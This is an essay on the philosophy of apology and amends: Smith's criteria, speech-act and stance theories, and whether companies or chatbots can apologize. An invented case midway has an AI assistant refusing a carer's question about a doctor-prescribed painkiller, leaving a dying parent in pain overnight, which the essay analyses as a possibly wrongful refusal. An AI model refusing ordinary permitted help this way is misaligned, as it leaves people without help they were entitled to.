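# Whether AI systems, companies and states can apologize or make amends

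## What an apology is and what it requires

In an apology, the speaker admits a deed to someone it wronged, admits that it was wrong and takes responsibility for it. Most apologies are between two people, but companies and governments also apologize, and they began to do so much more often towards the end of the twentieth century. The entry *Apology* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the French railway company SNCF, which apologized for transporting Jews to the extermination camps during the Nazi occupation, and the Canadian government, which apologized to Maher Arar for what he went through after his rendition to Syria.

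AI systems now say they are sorry too. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives an example from October 2024. A user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that and wanted "to help make things right."

People disagree about whether a railway company, a government or a chatbot can really apologize, and much of the disagreement is about what an apology requires of the person who makes it. These requirements are easiest to see in a small wrong between two people.

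### Four answers to an accusation

In sociology, an "account" is a statement that explains conduct others did not expect or do not approve of, such as a driver's answer when a neighbour asks about a fence the driver backed into. Scott and Lyman introduced the idea in 1968 and named two kinds, the excuse and the justification (definitions quoted in Poulson, 2017). Later writers added the apology and the denial. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, distinguishes the four by whether the speaker admits doing the act, admits that it was wrong, and admits being responsible for it.

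- In an apology the driver admits all three. "I backed into your fence. I wasn't looking, and it's my fault."
- In an excuse the driver admits the deed but not the responsibility. "I did hit it, but the brakes failed."
- In a justification the driver admits the deed and stands by it. "I did hit it, because a child ran out and it was the fence or her."
- In a denial the driver does not admit the deed at all. "That wasn't my car."

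Earlier researchers defined the four by the bad outcome the speaker was explaining. Kureha defines them by the act, because people can owe an apology for what they meant to do as well as for the result.

People often combine an apology with an excuse or a justification. *Apology and forgiveness*, a book chapter on blame, holds that a person who caused harm without being morally responsible for it still owes a "minimal apology", an expression of regret, before offering the excuse or justification. This matches ordinary manners. A driver who blamed the brakes and never said sorry would seem rude, even if the explanation were true. But a minimal apology does not admit fault, so in the stricter sense it is a polite way to begin an excuse.

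The speaker also doesn't have to state all three admissions. Kureha treats them as crucial but does not call them strictly essential, since people can apologize with very few words or none. A driver who turns up the next morning, visibly embarrassed, with a new fence panel has probably apologized.

### Sorry without fault

The English word "sorry" can express sympathy or an apology, which causes confusion. At a funeral, "I'm sorry for your loss" expresses sympathy without raising the question of responsibility. The speaker did not cause the death, and there may have been no wrongdoing.

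"I'm sorry if you were offended" is a different case, because here there usually is a deed, and the speaker did it. The sentence steps around it. The "if" leaves open whether anything bad happened, and what might have happened is a feeling in the listener, where there should have been an act by the speaker. Kureha's complaint about such phrases is that they reduce the wrong to the victim's perception of it and blur the question of whether the act was wrong at all. (By the same test, Copilot's "sorry to hear that" is sympathy. It admits nothing about the $130.)

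Some people deliberately blur the difference between saying "sorry" to express sympathy and saying it to admit fault. *Just Apologies* (Smith, 2013) quotes a lawyer at a large firm who tells other litigators they can safely say "I'm sorry" because it is not the same as "I'm at fault". The lawyer is right about the English, but Nick Smith, a philosopher and former trial lawyer who has written two books on apology, objects to using the ambiguity as a tactic. He also complains that some researchers distort their measurements by counting every "sorry" as an apology, including "I'm sorry your grandmother passed away".

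Listeners do seem to notice the difference between a full apology, which accepts responsibility, and a partial one, which only expresses sympathy. Smith reports an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt, who asked people whether they would take a settlement offer from someone who had injured them. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept. A full apology raised that to 73%, while a partial apology lowered it to 35%. Fewer people were inclined to reject the offer after a partial apology than after none (25% against 43%), but the share who could not decide rose from 5% to 40%, apparently because they were unsure how to take the apology.

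It is less clear how much harm hollow apologies do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *I Was Wrong*, Smith's first book on the subject, questions whether many people fall for them, because celebrities who are sorry that "people were offended" know what they are doing, and so does the audience. But Smith cites a 2009 study from Nottingham in which 45% of customers with a grievance withdrew their complaint after an electronic apology that should have looked obviously insincere, while only 23% withdrew it for cash. The study doesn't prove that anyone was fooled, since some customers may just have liked the courtesy, but it does show that an apology can work on people without being a good one, so its effects are poor evidence of its quality.

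### The conditions most authors share

Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have drawn up lists, of varying length, of what a proper apology contains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they increasingly agree on four core conditions. The speaker must acknowledge that the thing happened and should not have, accept responsibility for it, feel regret and remorse, and promise not to do it again. Raper (2026), writing about apology in criminal justice, lists recognition, responsibility, remorse and redress. Redress means repairing the harm rather than promising not to repeat it, and many authors ask for both.

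Remorse is narrower than regret, because it is painful regret for an act on the grounds that the act was wrong. A burglar who regrets the burglary only because of the prison sentence feels regret but not remorse. Smith's *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts* (2017) gives the example of a defendant named McDade, who told an Illinois court that he regretted "getting in the situation that I got in" and wanted to go home to his family. The appeal court took him to be sorry for what he had done to himself. Smith sensibly warns that inarticulate people often talk like this even when they care about the victim.

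Accounts of apology differ on whether an apology without remorse is still an apology. In speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, the sincerity condition of a speech act is the state of mind a speaker must have for the act to be sincere. For a promise, that is the intention to keep it. For an apology, it is regret or, on more demanding accounts, remorse. Someone who promises with no intention of delivering has still made a promise, and can still break it. On the usual view, an insincere apology is likewise real but defective. The philosopher Richard Joyce, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls sincerity "usually a desirable feature" of an apology but not a necessary one. Other authors include remorse in the definition, which makes a remorseless apology only an imitation. Much of the argument over companies and machines depends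 on which of these two views one holds.

### Smith's twelve features

The longest and strictest of the well-known lists is Smith's. In *I Was Wrong* (2008) he describes what he calls a categorical apology, the fullest kind a person can give. In plain words, it has these features:

1. It gets the facts right, in enough detail that both sides agree on what happened.
2. It accepts blame for the wrong, where a lesser apology might offer only sympathy.
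3. It comes from someone with standing, that is, from the one who is responsible.
4. It names each harm separately, and does not confess to a small wrong in order to avoid a larger one.
5. It says which moral principle each harm violated.
6. The apologizer really holds that principle, in common with the victim.
7. It treats the victim as a moral agent, a person with the right to judge and answer back.
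8. It expresses unconditional regret: the apologizer thinks the act was a mistake and wishes it undone.
9. It reaches the victim, and is not just a remark to third parties or a private thought.
10. It commits the apologizer to reform and redress, and the apologizer follows through.
11. The apologizer makes it for the right reasons, to help the victim and affirm the broken principle.
12. The apologizer has fitting emotions, such as sorrow, guilt and sympathy.

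(Smith's guidelines for criminal courts have thirteen items, because there he splits reform from redress.)

Several elements of a categorical apology require more than they seem to. Smith dislikes the phrase "accepting responsibility" because a maintenance worker can take responsibility for a mess that someone else made. "I was wrong and I accept blame for X" is less ambiguous. On regret, he tells courts to be wary of an offender who calls the crime "the best choice she had", because she may well make the same choice again. He describes reform as lifelong and shown by a record of resisted temptations. Nobody can therefore fully judge a categorical apology on the day it is made.

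Smith applied the method in *Parsing Spitzer's Apology* (2008). Eliot Spitzer had just resigned as governor of New York over his involvement with a prostitution ring, and had publicly apologized for a "private failing". Smith found that Spitzer had admitted very little. Spitzer did not say what he had done or why it was wrong, only that he had not lived up to what people expected of him. Words like "deeply" and "sincerely" added nothing that a listener could check. But Smith did not conclude that Spitzer had failed to apologize. He compared the best apologies to promises, and suggested looking at Spitzer's again in ten years.

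Smith deliberately offers the twelve features as a benchmark, not a definition. *Varieties of Apologies* (2008), the book chapter that lists them, presents the categorical apology as the most robust and formal of several varieties. Smith says elsewhere that he has no interest in ruling on whether a given speech "is or is not" an apology. He wants to know which meanings it carries and which it lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, treats the twelve as conditions of validity, so that an apology missing any of them is not a proper one. That reading would disqualify nearly every apology ever made, including most of the good ones.

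Magnus and colleagues point out a reading between these, which treats the list as a cluster. Each feature counts towards something's being an apology, but none is required. Their test case is the recorded message that callers to a bank hear, "We apologize for the delay." They call this a rote apology, a perfunctory one that fits any occasion. It acknowledges a fact and reaches the person on the line, but has few of the other features. On the cluster reading it scores so low that it is an apology in name only, while on Smith's own reading it is still an apology, though a very thin one. So a low score on the twelve features does not by itself show that something is not an apology. Magnus and colleagues concede this, but go on to argue on other grounds that chatbots cannot apologize.

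### Amends and standing

Amends are what a wrongdoer does to repair a wrong, such as paying for the damage, correcting the record or changing the practice that caused it. Smith's list includes amends in the apology, under reform and redress. Keeping them separate is clearer because each can occur without the other. The driver can replace the fence without apologizing, or apologize fully for harm that no payment will repair.

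The law often provides for amends without an apology. Raper notes that thirty-seven American states have statutes on wrongful conviction, none of which mentions the word apology. The size of the amends is also a poor measure of remorse. Smith thinks a small sum that a poor prisoner worked hard to earn may show more contrition than a large check from a rich offender who feels nothing.

Anyone can pay money on a wrongdoer's behalf. If an insurer pays for the fence, the fence will be just as good. But the insurer cannot apologize for the driver, because it lacks standing, the relation to a wrong that entitles someone to apologize for it. In the simple case, only the person who did the wrong has standing. Smith allows others to help with an apology, as an interpreter does by translating it, but not to substitute for the offender. A lawyer cannot feel guilt for a client, and a parent who says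 "she is very sorry and accepts blame" has not apologized in the child's place. The same parent could apologize for having abandoned the child years before, because that was the parent's own act.

Even a speaker who is guilty of one wrong can lack standing to apologize for another. If a prosecutor charges a street dealer with money laundering he had no part in, Smith says, the dealer has no standing to accept blame for it, however sorry he is for selling drugs.

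A strict rule of this sort is awkward for an organization, which has to speak through a representative who may have done nothing wrong. It is awkward in another way for a machine that someone else built.

### An invented case: the carer's question

In an invented case, a carer is looking after a dying parent at home late one night. A doctor has prescribed a painkiller, but the carer is unsure how far apart to give the doses and asks an AI assistant. The assistant cannot see the prescription or the patient, and someone planning to misuse the drug could ask the same question, so it refuses, saying "I'm sorry, but I can't advise on doses." The carer waits, afraid of giving too much, and the parent spends the night in pain.

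In the morning the carer tells the assistant what happened. It replies: "I'm so sorry. You asked about a medicine your doctor had already prescribed, and I refused to help. Your parent was in pain all night because of that. I should have answered you, and I will do better."

The "sorry" of the night before was not an apology. It was a courteous way to say no, and if anyone had pressed the point, what lay behind it was a justification: the assistant had refused, and for a reason. The morning's words have a different form. They admit the deed, its wrongness ("I should have answered you") and, apparently, responsibility. Set against Smith's features, they come out like this:

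| Feature | What the words seem to show | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The question, the refusal and the night in pain | The assistant knows about the night only from the carer |
| Blame | "I should have answered you" | Whether the "I" refers to anything that can bear blame |
| Standing | The assistant speaks as the one who refused | Its developer trained it, and may be the one responsible |
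| Each harm | The parent's pain | The carer's own fear and helplessness go unmentioned |
| Principle named | Very little; the reply never explains why refusing was wrong | Which principle the refusal broke, if any |
| Principle shared | Only a hint, in "should" | Whether the assistant holds to any principle |
| Victim as moral agent | The carer appears as someone with a fair claim to an answer | Whether the assistant regards the carer in any way at all |
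| Unconditional regret | No "if" and no "but" | Whether it would refuse again tonight |
| Reaching the victim | The carer reads it | The parent, who suffered most, may never hear of it |
| Reform and redress | "I will do better" | Whether this exchange changes anything later; the reply offers no redress |
| Intentions | Nothing that words alone could settle | Whether the reply serves the carer or only soothes a customer |
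| Emotions | "So sorry" | Whether the assistant feels anything |

Judged by the twelve features alone, the assistant's reply is a better apology than the bank's recording or Spitzer's. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which chatbot apologies users prefer, uses the same features to distinguish two wordier styles. An empathic apology emphasizes respect for the victim, unconditional regret, good intentions and emotion, while an explanatory one emphasizes the facts, standing and the harms. The assistant's reply has some of each. A chatbot can produce either style on demand, which is one reason to be careful about reading much into the middle column.

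The doubts in the right-hand column have two sources, one of which has nothing to do with machines. A human pharmacist on a night telephone line might refuse a stranger for the same reason and hear the next day how the night went. If refusing was the right policy for someone who could not check the prescription, then "I should have answered you" is false, and the pharmacist would do better to offer sympathy and an honest justification. If the pharmacist means to refuse the next such caller too, Smith's worry about "the best choice she had" applies in full. What anyone owes the carer depends partly on whether the refusal was wrong, no matter who or what refused.

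The remaining doubts concern the speaker. Nobody would doubt that the pharmacist can feel guilt, hold a principle, or remember the call next week, but whether the assistant can do each of these is open or contested. Magnus and colleagues consider the question of feeling settled. They hold that sympathetic words that would express an emotion in a person are "just more words" from a chatbot. Kureha agrees that today's robots have no genuine regret and so cannot meet the sincerity condition, but denies that this settles whether it is permissible to build them to apologize.

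## Rival accounts of how an apology repairs a wrong

How much it matters whether an apologizer feels anything depends on what an apology does for the person who receives it, and that is harder to explain than it looks. Suppose the neighbour saw from her window as the driver backed into the fence, got out and stared at the damage. A friend has since told her how ashamed he is, and she can see how slowly he reverses now. He has nothing left to tell her, but she can still reasonably be annoyed that he has never come round to apologize.

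Helmreich (2013), in *More than Words*, treats it as the main difficulty for theories of apology that an apology has value even to a victim who already knows everything it conveys about the offender. If an apology only passed on information, it would be worthless to that victim. He also points out that apologies last in a way that ordinary statements do not. We can ask people whether they still hold an opinion they gave last year, but "Do you still apologize?" is a peculiar question because the apology is already in place.

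Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, imagines someone who knows that a friend regrets what he did, trusts him not to do it again and still counts him as a good friend. But the friend never apologized, and the matter feels unfinished. Bennett thinks this feeling reflects more than a habit of expecting certain words, because carrying on as if everything were normal would be a small moral compromise that only an apology would remove.

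### Saying as doing

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin supplied the starting point in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He noticed that people use some sentences to perform an act rather than describe one. A person who says "I promise" in the right circumstances thereby makes a promise. Austin called such utterances performative, and "I apologize" is one of them. This makes the neighbour's complaint less strange, since a creditor who is sure of a debtor's good intentions may still want a signature. But naming a ship is also a performative and repairs nothing, so Austin's idea does not explain why apologizing helps to repair a wrong.

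John Searle, who developed Austin's work, classed apologies as "expressives", speech acts that express a state of mind, in this case regret. Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, distinguishes expressing a state from reporting it. "I am really impressed by your performance" reports admiration, while "Bravo!" expresses it. He compares the mind to a lit room. Reporting is like passing the visitor a note under the door to identify the room, and expressing is like opening the shades. In an apology, the regret must be that the act was wrong, which brings it close to remorse.

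This view has some merit. Crying with a mourner usually comforts them more than saying that one is sad, and not only because tears are better evidence of sadness. Perhaps the neighbour has received plenty of notes under the door, but nobody has opened the shades.

### The Interview Apology

Helmreich invents a conversation to show that reports are not enough. Jill has confided a scandalous secret to Jack, who has given it away and then seems to avoid her for days. When she confronts him, she asks whether he told, whether he meant to, whether it was wrong, whether he regrets it because it was wrong, and whether he will do it again. His answers, such as "No, obviously" to the last question, are all proper and only a word or two long.

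Jack's statement would have many of Smith's twelve features. He has admitted the deed and the blame, regretted it for the right reason, and said he won't do it again. He said all this to Jill, the person he wronged, and meant her to believe it. But Jill could rightly say that he still hasn't apologized.

Jack might have apologized if the woman questioning him had asked one more question, "Do you apologize?", and he had answered "Yes." Helmreich replies that, if so, this last "yes" would have done something that the earlier ones did not, and a theory of apology has to explain what, since Jack's beliefs and feelings were the same a moment earlier.

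Jack also volunteers nothing. But his taking the initiative can't matter merely as a sign of how sorry he is, because then it would be one more piece of information. Initiative isn't enough, either. An essay in The Point describes a person who hurts a friend's feelings, refuses to apologize, and then immediately phones her sister to confess everything. The confession is spontaneous and complete, but the friend still hasn't had an apology. The essay explains that the sister won't be checking whether the contrition is genuine, whereas apologizing to the victim is like taking a test. Jack only answers his victim's questions, and the caller confesses freely but to someone else, so neither has done anything to put matters right with the victim.

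### Whether the feeling has to be there

A follower of Searle could say that Jack's trouble is his flat tone, since he reported his regret without expressing it. Helmreich's answer relies on timing. An apology can be late, and lateness is a further wrong. Suppose a man realizes he has wronged someone and waits outside the victim's office to apologize. When the victim comes out, the man is certain that he did wrong and owes the apology, but he notices that he isn't feeling much at that moment. If an apology were the display of a felt emotion, he ought to keep quiet, just as he ought not to shout "Bravo" at a concert that didn't move him. But he should plainly apologize then, even though nobody can have a duty to feel a pang during the few seconds it takes someone to walk past.

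The other option is to define regret as believing the act was wrong and wishing one had not done it, rather than as a painful feeling. Expressing regret is then much the same as stating a belief, which Jack has already done.

This is a good argument, but it shows only that an apologizer need not be feeling remorse while speaking, not that someone who had never felt any could apologize. Grief isn't felt continuously either, and a widow who laughs at lunch can still be grieving. Remorse could likewise be a lasting condition that hurts from time to time. The man outside the office would then be remorseful even at a moment when he feels nothing.

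Bennett also connects apology to remorse, but through the form the apology takes. He argues that an action expresses an emotion when its form suits that emotion, as kneeling suits reverence, even if the person does not feel it at the time. He might feel confident before a lecture, for example, but pretend that his legs had turned to jelly out of solidarity with more nervous speakers. The humble forms of apology suit remorse because an offender who uses them stands back from himself, as others have stood back from him. This explains how people can put real feeling into fairly standard words and gestures. But Bennett insists that, at least for serious wrongs, an apology without genuine remorse will not allow others to resume normal relations with the offender.

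### Withdrawing what the wrong implied

Pamela Hieronymi, in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001), asks how a victim could ever have good reason to give up her resentment. To forgive the act, rather than excuse it or shrug it off, she must go on believing that it was wrong, that the offender is someone we can expect better from, and that nobody ought to treat her like that. But those beliefs are what justified her resentment.

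She resolves this by adding a fourth. Actions reveal how the people who do them value others. If nobody apologizes for a wrong, punishes it or otherwise marks it as wrong, it continues to imply that such treatment of the victim is acceptable. She says that the past act "makes a claim", and admits that this is a metaphor. The victim resents that claim, and her resentment is a protest against it. When the offender renounces the deed, the protest loses its point, and the victim can drop it without changing her mind about anything else. Later events often change what an earlier one means. If a husband walks out, his wife will probably see their wedding vows differently, even if she still thinks he meant them at the time.

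The case of the knowing neighbour seems to count against this account, because she already knows that the driver has renounced the deed. Hieronymi offers an answer, though she was addressing a different question, about what is left for forgiveness to do once an offender has repented. She argues that an offender does not alone determine what his act means, so he cannot cancel that meaning by privately changing his mind. He has to ask the victim to recognize the change, and she ratifies it by accepting his apology. On this view, the ashamed driver has changed his mind but still needs to ask the neighbour to recognize the change.

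Ratifying a change of heart does not require much trust. The victim has to believe that the offender is sincere, meaning that he does not now intend to repeat the wrong, but she does not have to believe that he won't repeat it. For example, she can accept a drinker's apology and still keep the car keys in case he drinks again.

Roadevin (2017), in *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology*, reports an objection by the philosopher Adrienne Martin, who argues that a wrongdoer conveys that the victim deserves bad treatment only if he intends to convey it or at least tacitly believes it. Most people who owe an apology had no such thought, and were instead busy, greedy or inattentive. Roadevin replies that people can insult one another by accident, as when the chair of a meeting never notices that the women want to speak. Her own objection is that Hieronymi makes apology depend on the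 victim's feeling threatened, when a very self-assured victim may feel no threat and still deserve an apology.

That is not quite fair to Hieronymi, who locates the threat in the meaning of the act and not in the victim's feelings. Another of Roadevin's cases is harder for her to explain. A would-be murderer takes aim, something blocks the line of sight, and the target never finds out. An apology seems due, but it is hard to say what claim has persisted between them if only one of them knows that anything happened.

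### Recommitting to the victim

Martin's own account, in *Owning Up and Lowering Down* (2010), suits careless wrongs better. She asks how something as small as a gesture can give anyone a reason to forgive. Part of her answer, in a passage Bennett quotes, is that the victim needs to know the offender understands he acted from "an inadequate interpersonal commitment". A man who forgets to visit a friend in hospital may think very highly of her but not have cared enough to write the visit down. As Helmreich summarizes Martin's view, by apologizing he reaffirms commitments to her that he should have had all along.

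Martin distinguishes the reasons an apology gives from its effects on people. For example, a war criminal weeping on his knees may move people to pity even while they believe he doesn't deserve it. She also argues that some apologies give no reason to forgive but give a reason to continue the relationship or to let the wrongdoer stay in the community. That seems right, and much of the philosophical discussion misses it by treating forgiveness as the only possible purpose of an apology.

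If the recommitment is just a pledge to behave better, it is hard to explain why people apologize to the dying. Helmreich describes someone who apologizes to a dying friend for having waited too long to do what she asked. They have no future together for the pledge to cover. Neither do two strangers who will never meet again, yet an apology can still matter between them. Bennett adds that reassurance cannot be the whole point either, because the friend in his example is fully reassured and still wants the apology. He acknowledges that Martin's account also treats apology as a performance, so the criticism applies to only part of that account.

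Apologies also raise a puzzle about what an apologizer can honestly commit to. Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, considers people who know that their weakness of will is incurable. Couples repeatedly apologize to each other for the same failings, knowing they will probably do so again, and it is unclear whether they can really intend to change. He compares Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a million dollars for intending today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would cause a day of painful illness. The intention alone earns the money, so by tomorrow there will be no reason to drink, and anyone who sees that will find it hard to form the intention. Similarly, a man who knows he will give in tomorrow apparently cannot intend today to hold out. It would follow that weak-willed people can apologize only if they deceive themselves about their weakness. Bovens finds this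 hard to accept and admits that he doesn't quite know how to answer it.

### Lowering oneself

In Bovens's own account, an apology repairs a wrong mainly through the offender's humility. To wrong people is to give them less respect than they are due, and the offender bows his head, literally or figuratively, partly to make up the deficit with extra respect. Bovens borrows Kant's example of a wealthy man who, having offended a social inferior, must kiss that person's hand as well as apologize. Bowing also gives the victim the authority to accept or reject the apology. If she accepts, she restores the offender to the position of a moral equal. She may still think he acted as a scumbag would, but she no longer thinks he is one. Forgiveness takes longer, because it requires a change of feeling that nobody can produce at will.

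The point about authority fits Jack very well. Jill gets her answers, but none of them leaves anything for her to decide.

The extra respect is more doubtful. Helmreich gives a counterexample in which a teacher asks her most admiring student to criticize a manuscript and makes him promise to forget who she is. He comes to what looks like a glaring error and decides, out of awe, that he must have misread it. He has broken his promise and wronged her by being too deferential, so more deference is an odd way to repair the wrong. Bennett objects on different grounds to a related view held by the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy. Following Jean Hampton, he argues that a wrong cannot lower anyone's moral status, so the offender does not need to restore the victim's status by humbling himself.

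Roadevin keeps the idea of a deficit of respect but drops the idea of an excess. She argues that the respect must concern the particular wrong. She imagines a philosopher who unfairly doubts a friend's abilities and breaks a promise to invite him to speak at a conference. Later, the philosopher is short of speakers and invites the friend after all, as a plenary speaker. The invitation shows a great deal of respect, but none of it concerns the insult, so the friend is still waiting for an apology.

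### Apology as an offer

On Helmreich's own theory, a wrong has a second part, a way of treating the victim that continues after the act until something stops it. Suppose two people are talking in a café and one of them shouts abuse at the server. If the other waits for it to end and then picks up the conversation, he is behaving as though the abuse were acceptable, whatever he privately thinks. Offenders behave this way toward their victims whenever they carry on as before.

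Saying that the act was unacceptable does not repair a wrong by itself. A man who has kept a friend waiting for half an hour may protest, truthfully, that he values her time more than his own. But her complaint was that he acted as though her time were worth less, not that he believed it was, and correcting a belief does not change how he acted.

Paying for the damage is not enough either. Albie takes Annie's book without asking, and she buys another copy because she thinks she has lost hers. When he finds out, he puts down the money. That is exactly what he would do if it were fine to take people's books so long as one paid. (Helmreich isn't accusing everyone who pays compensation of thinking this way. His point is that payment alone does not rule it out.)

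He suggests that behaving like a debtor who cannot pay would rule it out. Someone who has ruined a priceless heirloom may offer the owner what money he has and ask her to take it, even though it doesn't cover the loss. Similarly, the apologizer presents whatever he is doing to make amends, including the apology, as less than the victim has a right to. He asks her to accept it, although she has no obligation to do so.

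Helmreich calls this kind of speech act stance-taking. A person has a stance when he accepts a claim about what is valuable or what someone ought to do, and for that reason acts, or is disposed to act, as though it were true. Accepting the claim means caring about the value in question as well as thinking the claim correct. Having a stronger stance in favour of abortion rights, for instance, means supporting them more strongly, not being more certain about them. To *take* a stance is to adopt it by saying something that gives the listener a right to hold the speaker to it.

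Some utterances that commit the speaker to something also carry it out. "Make yourself at home" is an act of hospitality, and it gives the guest grounds for complaint if the host then glares at her for opening the fridge. But "I pledge my loyalty" is not yet an act of loyalty. An apology resembles the invitation. It treats the victim as someone the offender owes more than he can repay, and it entitles her to demand that he keep treating her that way. If he is boasting about the deed a month later, she can say, "I thought you apologized," which she could not say if he had only repented in private.

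On this view, Jill can hold Jack only to his answer that he won't give away another secret. If he does, she can remind him of it, but nothing he said gives her a claim to repair or lets her decide whether the matter is closed.

Another philosopher, Andrew I. Cohen, defines an apology as a corrective offer, in which the wrongdoer offers something meant to help correct the wrong and the victim may accept or refuse it. In *Vicarious Apologies as Moral Repair* (2017), as Bennett reports, Cohen argues for understanding apologies by what they characteristically do rather than by features they must have. His account is looser than Helmreich's because it defines the offer's purpose without settling what the person apologizing must feel or requiring them to present the offer as inadequate.

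An apology is also easier to defend as an offer than as a request. Hallich, in *A Plea Against Apologies*, uses "apologising" to mean asking for forgiveness, and elsewhere he has argued that such a request undermines itself, because a truly remorseful offender thinks the victim's resentment is justified and so should not try to talk her out of it. Roadevin replies that the offender may hope for forgiveness without demanding it, and that he has to speak up anyway, since silence might look like condoning what he did. Hallich's paradox has much less force if the apology is an offer, because people can offer something without supposing that the other person ought to accept it.

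### Trouble for the stance

Helmreich's account seems to imply, absurdly, that someone who forgot to hand over ten cents in change owes more than can ever be repaid. He answers that the repair is insufficient only as a way to avoid treating the victim as someone it is acceptable to wrong and then compensate, and he allows that some wrongs are too slight to call for this at all. His answer is consistent, but the theory clearly fits betrayals better than trivial wrongs.

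Deathbed apologies are also a problem for Helmreich's account, since a commitment to treat someone differently seems to require time to carry it out. Helmreich replies that the commitment is conditional. A son can sincerely apologize to his dying father if he would treat him differently should the father recover, and he can still honour the commitment when he writes the eulogy. But a pledge to reform could be conditional in the same way, so the deathbed case is a weaker objection to pledges than Helmreich suggests. His account still has one advantage over pledges, because the apology is itself part of the better treatment, so the father receives some of it before he dies.

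Helmreich does not discuss the harder case of someone who treats an offence as acceptable so long as he apologizes afterwards. Suppose a man loses his temper every Friday and grovels every Saturday, always saying that no apology could be enough. If paying for the book is what Albie would do if taking and paying were acceptable, then groveling is what this man would do if shouting and groveling were acceptable. Helmreich could say that the man is not really in the apologetic stance, because someone in it would be disposed not to repeat the offence. But then the disposition would distinguish apologizing from paying for the book, which the form of words was supposed to do, and the apologies of Bovens's weak-willed couples would again be in doubt.

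Helmreich holds that an apology is sincere only if the speaker is in the stance or about to enter it, and means the commitment to the victim. He thinks insincerity badly damages an apology, and suggests that an insincere offer may not be an offer at all. That suggestion seems too strong, since an insincere promise is still a promise. Bennett's view is more plausible. He holds that an apology without remorse cannot free others to resume normal relations in good conscience, but that even a grudging apology may give the victim the right to call the offender to account later.

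Helmreich's conditions do not include any feeling, but he concludes that a human being could hardly meet them unfeelingly. To take the stance is to care about undoing something that cannot be undone, and people do not stay calm when their wishes are frustrated. He compares this to the way a bowler's body twists after the ball has gone into the gutter. An outburst of tears would be only a fit if the person had no grasp of why they owed an apology.

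### What each account asks of the apologizer

For Austin's purposes an apology takes little more than the right words in the right circumstances. The later accounts ask for more, and for different things:

| Account | Feeling | Judgment | Commitment | Answering to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Regret, if the apology is to be sincere | Only what the regret implies | None | None |
| Hieronymi | Remorse, as part of the change of heart | Essential: the act was not acceptable | No present intention to repeat it | The victim must regard the offender as a moral equal, and ratify the change |
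| Martin | Regret | "I flouted a legitimate norm" | Essential: a renewed commitment to the victim | Follows from the commitment |
| Bovens | Remorse and sympathy | "I was to blame" | Willingness to change, if not confidence | Essential: the victim decides whether to restore the offender |
| Helmreich | None as such | Accepting, in the sense of caring, that one owes repair | Essential | Essential: the victim can hold the offender to it |
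| Bennett | Essential for full repair | The same condemnation that others feel | To stay within the norms | The victim gains a right to call the offender to account |
| Cohen | Not part of the definition | There is a wrong to correct | To stand by the offer | The victim may accept or refuse |

These differences hardly matter for most apologies, because people who feel remorse usually also commit themselves and can usually be found again. They matter when an apology has some of these features but not others. Suppose a driver dents a parked car and, deeply ashamed, leaves an unsigned note saying how he feels and why, with enough money for the repair. The note is a fine apology by Searle's standard. It is badly defective by Helmreich's, because the owner cannot hold anyone to it, and by Bovens's it gives her no real say in whether to take him back as an equal.

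Suppose another driver has never felt guilt. He signs the note, admits the fault, says that money can't settle it, answers the phone whenever the owner rings and parks with great care for the next twenty years. Searle would have to call his apology insincere. Bennett would say that it makes him answerable to her but leaves the deeper repair undone. On Helmreich's account, the apology is sincere if a man who feels no guilt can still care about what he owes.

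## Whether a company can apologize without feelings of its own

A company is much like the driver who has never felt guilt. It can admit a fault, pay for the damage and take more care in future. Its employees may feel terrible about what happened, but nobody thinks the company itself does. Philosophers who believe it can still apologize have argued either that a company can have something that functions as guilt, or that the guilt of the people who run it can count as the company's own.

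### A view that no director holds

A company can regret something only if it can hold views. The best-known argument that companies can hold views comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) explains their argument, then criticizes claims that others have based on it. Suppose three directors must decide whether their firm owes an apology for a chemical spill. They agree that it does if the plant caused the spill, the managers could have foreseen it, and the managers could have prevented it.

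| | Plant caused it | Managers could have foreseen it | Managers could have prevented it | Firm owes an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on the last question, the firm refuses to apologize, although the majority's answers to the other three imply that it should. If they vote on the three reasons and accept whatever follows, the firm apologizes, although every director thinks it owes nothing. Pettit argues that organizations are under strong pressure to choose the second procedure. Outsiders can't deal with a body whose decisions contradict its stated reasons, and its decisions also have to be consistent from year to year. An organization that works like this is a group agent, with goals, beliefs and decisions that are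 not simply those of its members.

An apology requires somebody to judge that the deed was wrong. If no director believes in a company's apology, only the company itself makes that judgment. The apology may sound hollow, but it isn't necessarily so, because the company does judge the deed to be wrong.

### Acme and the river

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that a company with beliefs and goals can also have something close enough to guilt. Their method comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of or how it feels. They describe a state of mind by its usual causes and effects, ask which of these a responsible agent needs, and look for something in a company's structure that provides them.

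The argument begins with belief and desire. Acme, a fictional maker of industrial chemicals, holds that new products are a good way to increase profit. It aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible, and it decides to make steel additives. If the clean way of making them proves ruinously expensive, Acme will probably weaken its environmental goal. If customers love the clean version, Acme will advertise it. An agent with beliefs and desires would behave the same way.

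No one at Acme has to share these commitments. A director who loves the river can still vote to drop the environmental goal, because directors have to reason from the company's priorities and Acme ranks profit higher. Even if every director loved the river, the board could drop the goal by accident if the staff who drafted the proposals had left out the cleanest option.

Guilt is harder to account for. Björnsson and Hess list what usually goes with it. A guilty person believes that she is to blame for something bad and keeps thinking about it. She feels sad, and perhaps angry with herself. She puts up with harsh treatment, takes on the burden of repair and tries to change. At least part of this comes directly from her belief that she is to blame, rather than from a calculation that contrition will look good.

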